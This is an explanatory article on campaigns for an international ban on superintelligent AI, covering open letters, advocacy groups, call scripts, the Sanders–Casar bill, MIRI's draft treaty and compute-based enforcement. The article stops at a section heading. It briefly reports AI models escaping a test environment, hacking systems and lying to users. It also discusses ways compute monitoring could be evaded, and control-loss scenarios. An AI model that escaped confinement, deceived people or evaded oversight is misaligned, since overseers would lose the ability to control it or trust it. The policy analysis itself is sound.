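# Public campaigns for an international ban on general AI, and whether calling representatives changes policy

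## What are the campaigns asking for, and who runs them?

Campaigns for an international ban on general AI try to persuade governments to prohibit building AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Non-profit organisations run most of them. The campaigners mainly worry that people would lose control of such systems, which at worst could lead to human extinction. They publish open letters, brief legislators and draft treaties, and they ask members of the public to call and write to their elected representatives. Since September 2026 they have had a bill in the US Congress to support, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas. Whether calls and letters can get such a law passed, and then a treaty, depends at least as much on public opinion, lobbying, money and diplomacy as on facts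 about AI.

### General AI, superintelligence and the frontier

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person. A superintelligence (ASI) is far better than the best humans at most of those tasks. Frontier AI refers to the most capable models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones, so a frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable now.

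Campaigners and legislators differ on where general AI ends and superintelligence begins. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank behind several of the best-known open letters, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to its press officer, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The American bill has a lower threshold. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the usual definitions, such a system is general AI, so the bill would prohibit general AI under the name of superintelligence. In its Canadian *Campaign Statement*, the campaign group ControlAI instead defines superintelligent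 AI by its dangers, as AI that could act on its own to undermine a country's security, slip out of human control and destabilise relations between states.

These differences could determine whether a ban covers existing models. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as general AI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Astra would not obviously fall under FLI's definition, but under the bill's definition, Brockman came close to admitting that OpenAI already sells what the bill would ban.

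### Four different demands

People also use "ban", "pause" and "slowdown" loosely, as if they differed only in degree. There are four separate demands, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by what would end each proposed measure.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban, with no end date, on developing and deploying superintelligence. The bill would also instruct the US government to pursue international agreements to the same effect. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to go that far. A conditional prohibition ends when somebody establishes that its conditions hold, which might take five years or might never happen. A pause halts frontier development for a set time or until rules are in place. The Sanders and Casar bill also includes a pause, which would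 stop advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Under a slowdown, development continues at a reduced pace, by agreement among companies or by law.

Leaders of the AI industry have recently called for a slowdown themselves. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for one, days after an employee had quit over safety. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly agreed, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. The whole shift took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei also wanted independent auditors and global cooperation on rules. For someone who favours a ban, though, he concedes much more about the danger than about the remedy, since under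 his plan "progress will still seem fast".

The conditional prohibition and the pause overlap, and either can become permanent. PauseAI (2024), a volunteer movement, says in its written proposal that the problem of controlling advanced AI may have no solution, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. The pause it wants could therefore be permanent. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed FLI's call for a prohibition, described it in a press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", merely a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same release, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. Both descriptions are defensible, because the prohibition works rather like drug licensing if developers can show that their systems are safe, and like a ban if they cannot.

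### The open letters, 2023 to 2026

The first big public appeal asked for much less than a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in a public and verifiable pause of at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories stressed that they did not want to pause AI development in general. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Musk, Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and three research scientists at DeepMind. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*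 (2025).

Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) gives the full sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement commits signatories to no policy, which is probably why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it. Meta's leaders did not. The ban campaigns still quote it to legislators as evidence that the industry itself sees a risk of extinction.

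The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and two partner organisations aimed the next large appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at diplomats. They released it in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and how people must never use them. The organisers deliberately did not endorse a specific list, but their examples included AI control over nuclear launches, systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that operators could not immediately shut down after losing control of them.

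The call mentions neither extinction nor a ban on superintelligence. When readers asked about this, one of the organisers said they had deliberately left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. On superintelligence, the organisers pointed to the red line on self-improvement, which they meant to cover its precursors. One reader doubted that this would work, since laboratories already use AI to write code and help design hardware, and requiring a human to rubber-stamp the machine's decisions might slow things very little. That worry seems fair. The red lines attracted broad support but left the hardest definition for later.

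FLI made the opposite trade-off a month later. Its superintelligence statement is again one sentence long, but it demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement was launched on 22 October 2025, the day of Semafor's report, although Hardin's press release is now dated 27 March 2026 on the institute's website. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement has no six-month term and does not ask laboratories to act voluntarily. It also targets a kind of system that may not exist yet, whereas the letter covered any model stronger than GPT-4. The statement does not specify who would judge whether the scientists agree, or how much public support counts as strong.

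The signatories drew more attention than the wording. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the Pope's adviser on AI; Prince Harry and Meghan Markle; and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. In *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, Transformer singled out Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, as a sign of how strong the concern had become on the religious right. (Transformer disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher.) The White House did not share this concern. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and its AI lead, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

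*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) widened the coalition again but diluted the demand for a prohibition by making it one of 33 principles, grouped under five themes. Its drafters worked in several in-person workshops and ratified the text in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's copy is dated 26–28 January 2026, and the declaration was published on 4 March. One principle, "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the October prohibition with both of its conditions. Two others would require off-switches on powerful systems and ban designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Most of the remaining principles concern other matters, including chatbots that form emotional attachments with children, labels on AI-generated content, monopolies, personal data, legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives.

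That breadth attracted organisations with members and money. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, lists the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also endorsed the 33 principles. The full list of endorsing organisations is less impressive than its length suggests, because it includes a travel site and a sports photography business, and several names appear twice. An endorsement also doesn't show which principles attracted the endorser, since a teachers' union, for example, may care much more about chatbots and children than about superintelligence.

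### The organisations

FLI was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Two physicists, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, are its public faces. It organises letters and also buys advertising. Its Protect What's Human advertising campaign began in February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million. On superintelligence, FLI supports the conditional prohibition of October 2025, but it stresses that it wants more AI of other kinds, such as controllable tools for medicine, energy or education.

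The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is the oldest of the groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system share human values. This is now known as the alignment problem, and the institute spent most of two decades working on it. By 2020 its leaders doubted that the research would succeed in time. From 2023 they turned to public outreach, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

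In its account of itself, MIRI makes its strictest demand, that all AI development stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Its page for volunteers asks for an urgent, international pause on frontier AI, which is closer to what its own policy staff have drafted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe applications. MIRI calls its demand a pause, but it is in substance a conditional ban, because it has no fixed term and a scientific problem must be solved before it ends.

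ControlAI concentrates on legislators. Andrea Miotti founded it, and Connor Leahy, who signed the 2023 pause letter as head of an AI company, directs its American work. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* describes its method as meeting everyone relevant in the democratic process, telling them about the risk, and asking them to act, "systematically and repeatedly". The group wants a global prohibition on developing superintelligent AI, and its page about its US work lists no conditions for lifting the prohibition. It rejects policies that it thinks don't address the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres. In Canada it asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to enforce a prohibition, and its supporters there include Liberal and Conservative members of parliament, several senators and the Bloc Québécois.

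PauseAI, which started in 2023, is trying to build a mass movement. It had spent less than $600,000 by 2026 and had organised groups in more than 15 countries, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. (PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leaders and approach.) PauseAI publicly demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding treaty. Under its more specific written proposal of 2024, an international agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only with a guarantee of safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developer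 expected its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, would be exempt. The GPT-4 threshold is now out of date because companies already sell far stronger models, and the rule would bar them from training new ones that merely match those.

Some in the movement are less exact. In *Pause World*, the PauseAI organiser Elmore writes that the treaty and the pause could each take many forms, and that even a treaty between only the United States and China would be an improvement. Da Rui and Fournes go further, calling the pause a means they would drop if they found a better one. They keep it because a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand".

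Da Rui and Fournes also give the fullest account of why ordinary people should contact politicians. In their view, ControlAI and MIRI supply the briefings and policy drafts, and PauseAI supplies voters. A legislator who is convinced by a briefing may still do nothing, because no constituent has raised the subject and she would lose allies by acting on it. Da Rui and Fournes say they saw an example at their conference in Brussels, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them and asked for more public support.

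Other voters come to the campaign through causes that have little to do with extinction. Food & Water Watch, an American group that campaigns on food, water and the climate, offers a form letter for the Sanders and Casar bill. Its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* warns of human extinction but also complains about "dirty AI data centers" that ruin communities. *No More Blank Checks for AI*, an open letter on Resistbot, a service that turns text messages into letters to Congress, asks legislators to cosponsor both the superintelligence bill and a separate moratorium on data centres. Its main grievances are electricity bills, water and jobs.

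This is awkward for the older groups. ControlAI does not support the moratorium. Da Rui and Fournes want their movement "focused squarely on catastrophic AI risk" and are wary of general anti-AI feeling, which they think could turn inflammatory and damage the cause's credibility. But worries about utility bills and jobs are common, perhaps more so than worries about superintelligence, and could help win votes for legislation.

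### What a caller actually says

The telephone script on 5 Calls, a website that supplies callers with scripts and contacts, is typical of what these groups provide. *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* begins with a few paragraphs of background on two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model broke into nearly all of an agency's classified systems during an authorised security test. The visitor then phones the legislator's office and reads out about seventy words, which takes around half a minute. Callers give their name, city and postal code, say they are constituents, and urge the legislator to cosponsor and support H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. They give one reason, that AI capabilities are developing at a speed that could exceed human understanding, and add that companies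 need the means to regain control in an emergency.

ControlAI supplied the script, but the request in it is much smaller than ControlAI's own demand. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, report serious safety incidents and submit systems for testing before deployment. Developing superintelligence would remain legal. The script doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. A modest bill with sponsors from both parties is presumably easier to ask for, but a legislator who hears only this script could support everything in it and still oppose a ban.

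ControlAI's *Write to your representative*, a template letter for any country, asks legislators to call publicly for new laws and to help form a coalition to ban superintelligence. The letter quotes the CAIS sentence on extinction and points out that several of the largest companies nevertheless aim to build superintelligence. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers a three-step tool for contacting representatives by email, letter or phone, which ControlAI estimates takes one to three minutes. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* similarly lets users enter their details, edit the message if they wish, and send it.

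Resistbot asks for even less effort. Supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill can text a short code to a five-digit number to add their names to *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a letter that a user called Michael posted on 10 September 2026. The letter asks members of Congress to cosponsor the bill and vote for it, and concedes in passing that the definition of superintelligence is contested. The 5 Calls script also asks callers who reach voicemail to leave their full street address so that the office will tally the call.

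## What would a ban prohibit, and how would it be enforced?

Callers who support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are asking for more than a ban on superintelligence. The sponsors unveiled the full bill on 23 September 2026, as H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems that show certain warning signs, pause large-scale AI development, create a new cabinet department and set prison terms of up to 20 years. It leaves restrictions in other countries to diplomacy. Diplomats could start from the detailed draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025.

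The bill defines forbidden systems mostly by what they can do, which nobody knows for certain until someone has trained them. MIRI's draft instead uses the number of arithmetic operations in training. An inspector can check that number in advance, but it becomes a worse guide to danger every year.

### How the bill defines superintelligence

The sponsors raised their threshold during September. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on the 3rd covered systems that "match" human performance. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the finished bill covers a system if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also describes a system that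 "exceeds" human cognitive ability, reporting for the Associated Press, which saw the bill before other news organisations did.

The wording of 3 September would probably have covered some models on sale in late 2026, including OpenAI's Astra. It also covered systems that were easy to modify, so a company could hardly have avoided the ban by arguing that its model fell slightly short.

The bill's wording requires a model to exceed people, not just match them, so whether current models meet the definition depends on which people a court or regulator would compare them with. A frontier model probably already beats an average adult at most tasks that can be set in writing. The case is weaker against specialists. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation in November 2026, Hammond credits frontier models with mathematical discoveries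 worthy of a Fields Medal, made in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars. Even so, he describes the new agents as exceeding experts along "multiple dimensions", which may be far fewer than most, and expects the remaining cognitive domains to follow in the near future. The strongest models of late 2026 would therefore probably fall outside the definition if compared with a specialist in each field, but might well meet it if compared with an ordinary adult. Someone would also have to decide how to count domains, for instance whether mathematics is one domain or twenty.

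Ordinary usage would give a court little help in interpreting "superintelligence", because the word has lately become a general term for AI in Washington. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would use it because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the term for all its AI research, testing and guidelines on its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which it last revised a week after the bill came out. Hammond's think tank renamed its AI policy programme in the same way. In that sense, a ban on superintelligence would be a ban on AI, so a court would have to rely on the statutory definition to decide what the ban covers.

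### The precursor list

Nobody can test directly for the other half of the definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. A regulator would have to look for lesser abilities that suggest it, and the bill lists them.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one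 of these characteristics, and deployment includes use inside the company that built the system.

That last detail would bar a company from keeping a powerful model off the market and using it privately to build the next one, which is what people who fear a runaway process worry about most. The word "possess" also extends the ban beyond developers. Anyone can download the weights of some strong models (the numbers that make up the trained system), and a person who kept a copy of a qualifying model on a private server would apparently be breaking the law.

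American law has used lists of features before, in the federal assault weapons ban of 1994. The ban identified some guns by model and others by combinations of features, and manufacturers kept selling rifles without the listed features. Sponsors of an AI ban might welcome the same response from developers, since a model that truly cannot hack is safer. But developers can't remove an ability from a model the way a gunsmith removes a bayonet mount. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal, and that people can fairly easily write inputs that bring out behaviour the developers tried to suppress. A model that refuses to hack until somebody finds the right prompt arguably still has the capacity.

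There is strong evidence that existing models show one of the listed characteristics, the ability to hack. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published on ControlAI's blog, reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. It also reports that in August the company announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its systems, the most dangerous rating on its own scale. Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. For AI research, Reason cites an estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. It is debatable whether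 a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating it.

Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories already build, and this seems right. The sponsors may well intend that result, since they announced the bill by warning that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If Reason's reading is right, changing "match" to "exceed" in the main definition made little practical difference, because the precursor list covers general AI anyway, along with many less capable systems. As Reason describes the clause, the prohibition also applies to any system with a listed characteristic, whatever the size of its training run, so "deceive humans", read literally, could cover quite small chatbots.

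The criminal penalties, which according to Reason apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, make this breadth more serious. In American criminal law, people generally act recklessly when they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and proceed anyway. Recklessness is a more workable standard than intent alone, which would let off almost everyone because AI developers usually discover what a model can do only after training it. But a company that openly warns that its next model may be good at hacking would give prosecutors evidence that it knew the risk. Unless the rules protected such warnings, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them.

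Casar later proposed a "skinny bill" in a podcast interview released on 11 November. This smaller law would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Asked how it would work, he referred to the larger bill, which Reason found uses the term once and does not define it. Programmers at AI companies already use AI for much of their work, so a narrow law would need a definition that separates this from a process that runs by itself.

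### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause has a clearer scope. It would start at once and cover advanced AI systems. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke with some enthusiasm about medical breakthroughs. Much medical AI, such as a model trained only to read scans, takes far fewer operations to train than the threshold.

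The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, so the length of the pause would depend on budgets and appointments as well as on science. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

After the pause, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would first need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, it would have to submit a plan before development began and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. A board of experts would advise the department on scientific and technical matters. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence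 that had been built.

The duty to supervise removal may be how the sponsors reconcile the precursor list with their assurance that most AI could continue. A company whose model could hack would presumably have to remove that ability under supervision, and would face prosecution if it kept the model as it was. The plan before development would have to forecast the model's abilities, because a developer can't know them in advance. The department would have to judge whether the forecast was credible before it allowed training to start, so it would need staff who understand frontier training about as well as the companies do.

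Individuals who violate or try to circumvent the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty", the term used in the summary. Such a severe penalty makes sense because a fine would be a weak deterrent for a company that expected enormous profits from a superintelligence. Juries and prosecutors may still be reluctant to dissolve a large employer over a model that did no damage.

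The bill would require the department to work with the State Department towards international agreements that ban superintelligence, and would make it American policy to use allied coordination and export controls for the same purpose. Congress can't oblige other countries to agree, however. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

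### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The researchers therefore designed an agreement that the United States and China would lead and nearly every other state would eventually join.

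The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Keeping the council small is deliberate, because the fewer governments have to consent, the faster they can change the rules when the technology changes. (Whether either government would sign is another matter.)

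The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". MIRI defines superintelligence much more narrowly than the bill does, as a system substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. But the draft is meant to stop progress earlier, before anyone creates general AI that could automate AI research. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a given system is superintelligent, because the binding rules concern training, chips and research.

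#### Limits on training

The draft sets two limits on training compute. It bans all training above a Strict Threshold of 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run. Training below 10^22 operations needs no approval.

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Both came out in 2025, and neither was the strongest model at the time. The draft would forbid anyone to train another model of that size, whereas the pause in the American bill, set at 10^25, would not apply to it. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is more permissive still. According to the summary on Congress Docket, it defines advanced AI as a system that took more than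 10^26 operations to train, which is a hundred times MIRI's limit.

MIRI's researchers set low limits on training because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. The draft would freeze AI at roughly its present level, and people could keep using existing models as long as these were safe.

#### Chips

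Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are much easier to find than software. The draft would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

This cap would hinder large secret training runs more than small ones. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run job might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would perform about 7 × 10^20 operations a day. They would need nearly four years to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24, which is long enough to make secret training unattractive, but only two weeks to pass the lower threshold of 10^22. A small unregistered cluster could therefore carry out training that legally requires approval, and inspectors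 could not rely on registration to find it. Lower-precision arithmetic would roughly halve both times.

Governments would have to find existing chips before they could control them. Scher and colleagues list several ways to find them: supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site at short notice) and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the owners were running existing models, which would be legal, or training new ones.

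#### States outside the agreement

Export controls would cut off states that stayed out from AI chips and the supplies for making them. The coalition could add other pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans. States that joined would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft provides for the coalition to disrupt the project. That could presumably mean anything from sabotage to military force, and it is the part of the plan most likely to lead to war. But without it, a single determined government with enough chips could defeat the agreement.

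### Why a compute limit erodes

A limit on training compute holds back capabilities only while training methods stay the same, and they have been improving fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach a given level of capability with about a sixth of the operations needed a year earlier.

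If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, after three years it would take 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23. The table continues the calculation, again assuming that an H100 achieves half of its 10^15 operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Status under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 26,000 | Illegal |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 4,300 | Illegal |
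| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 710 | Illegal |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 120 | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | about 20 | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3 or 4 | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| 6 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 1 | Legal without approval |

The compute needed to reach the same capability would fall below the American bill's 10^25 threshold after about fifteen months, and below MIRI's Strict Threshold after just over two and a half years. At 2025 prices, the chips for the first run would cost around $800 million, which only a few companies and governments could afford, while the chips for the same result three years later would cost less than $4 million. In the fourth year, the run would almost fit on a cluster small enough for people to keep unmonitored under the draft.

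Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect this erosion, writing that models trained at the Strict Threshold will be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. After three more years of sixfold annual gains, a training run of just under 10^24 operations would match one of about 2 × 10^26 today, twice the threshold in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

The table probably overstates how smoothly this would go. Some improvements may help large runs much more than small ones, in which case the most impressive capabilities would still need more than a handful of chips. The sixfold rate also comes from a period in which companies spent enormous sums on research, and a ban would end much of that spending. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap on chips would probably slow progress in algorithms too. If the pace halved, so that efficiency improved about 2.4-fold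 a year instead of sixfold, the limit of 10^24 would hold the example capability back for about five years, which is better but still well short of the decades that MIRI thinks might be necessary.

The council in MIRI's draft could keep lowering the limit, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of advanced AI, subject to approval by Congress. But to keep up with sixfold gains, regulators would have to divide the limit by six every year. After three years, a limit of 10^24 operations would fall to 4.6 × 10^21, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week. Regulators would then have to police computers that many university laboratories can afford and, after a few more years, individual chips.

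### Restricting research

This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work on algorithms that advances AI towards superintelligence, and work that would undermine verification. The latter might include a method for training one large model across many small, scattered clusters, which would make the sixteen-chip cap almost useless. The restrictions would start with certain machine learning research and might expand later.

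The American bill prohibits certain systems but has no obvious restriction on research, so a researcher who found a way to train models with a tenth of the operations could apparently still publish it. The closest precedent in American law for restricting such research is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. But nuclear weapons design was always the work of a small number of people in government laboratories, whereas thousands of people around the world work on machine learning, many of them at universities. The same mathematics also improves both medical and frontier models, so a rule narrow enough to spare medical work would leave room for work that improves frontier models.

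Research is also much harder to observe than a data centre. A better training method might fit on a few pages, and its inventor might need only a few chips to test it. MIRI proposes to check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower protections and similar measures. These should work reasonably well against a large company, where hundreds of employees would have to keep the research secret, but poorly against a small government-backed group.

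AI models could also make a ban harder to enforce, a problem that could only partly be anticipated when the draft was written in 2025. If models now do a growing share of AI research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, the existing models that the draft leaves in use could help find the forbidden algorithms. Interviewing human researchers wouldn't reveal much about that. Inspectors would need to know what people were asking permitted models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. The bill handles this danger better, at least on paper, because its precursor list outlaws any model that can automate the research, but this would also outlaw today's best models.

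### Which checks exist and which are only proposed

The oldest enforcement methods are available now. Governments control exports of advanced chips, run intelligence services, and have decades of experience with nuclear inspections. They can detect the electricity use of a large data centre, require companies to declare their chips and training runs, and punish false declarations. No international body has applied these methods to AI chips on a scale close to that of MIRI's draft, but the obstacles are mostly political and organisational.

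Outside estimates of training compute are a poor substitute for direct access. When Scher and colleagues charted the training compute of notable models, they had confident estimates for only some of them because public data was lacking. If outsiders can't confidently estimate the compute used for some well-known commercial models, a government would be unlikely to rely on the same methods to check a rival's secret project. It would want on-site inspectors or measurements from the chips themselves.

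Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that would show what the owner was using them for, which would reduce the need for inspections. Nobody has finished developing these mechanisms, and until they exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. Such access is possible with current means, but they concede that it could leak sensitive information. Data centres hold commercial and military secrets that neither the United States nor China would want the other to see.

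Telling training apart from ordinary use is a hard technical problem. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, a model spends most of its time producing answers. A program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. To someone who monitors only the chips, much of this looks like a model serving customers. A limit on training alone also doesn't count the compute used to run a model afterward, which can improve performance without new training because models often solve more problems when they work longer on each one.

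Interest in better verification tools extends beyond the ban campaigns. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND recommended in September 2026 that the United States develop technology to verify potential agreements, as part of a strategy to keep its options open. RAND's stated purpose includes American geopolitical advantage, so it is not calling for the agreement that MIRI proposes. But its recommendation implies that the United States still has to build the verification technology.

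MIRI's researchers judged in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. After a year of sixfold gains, a training run at the Strict Threshold should now achieve roughly what 6 × 10^24 operations achieved when they wrote. That is slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, the near-frontier models they had counted as forbidden. They also propose introducing the agreement in stages, which is more realistic than adopting it all at once, but each year spent on the early stages would weaken the limits in the same way.

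## What is the case for a ban?

Supporters of a ban ask governments to freeze AI at roughly its present level, perhaps for decades, and to send inspectors into data centres. They accept that this is drastic, and Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. The argument for making an exception has five premises:

1. Companies may build superintelligence soon.
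2. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably controllable.
3. If control fails, the failure could be worldwide and irreversible.
4. Competition stops any one company or country from holding back alone.
5. Only a binding prohibition across countries removes the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI hold all five in their strongest form. The central claim of their book, as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". ControlAI makes much the same argument. FLI and Yoshua Bengio are less sure of the outcome, and Bengio has recently asked for licensing.

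People can accept the argument without being as certain as MIRI. Suppose someone estimates a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that its developers would then fail to control it, and a 50% chance that such a failure would be irreversible. The combined chance of permanent catastrophe is 10%, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

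### How soon could it arrive?
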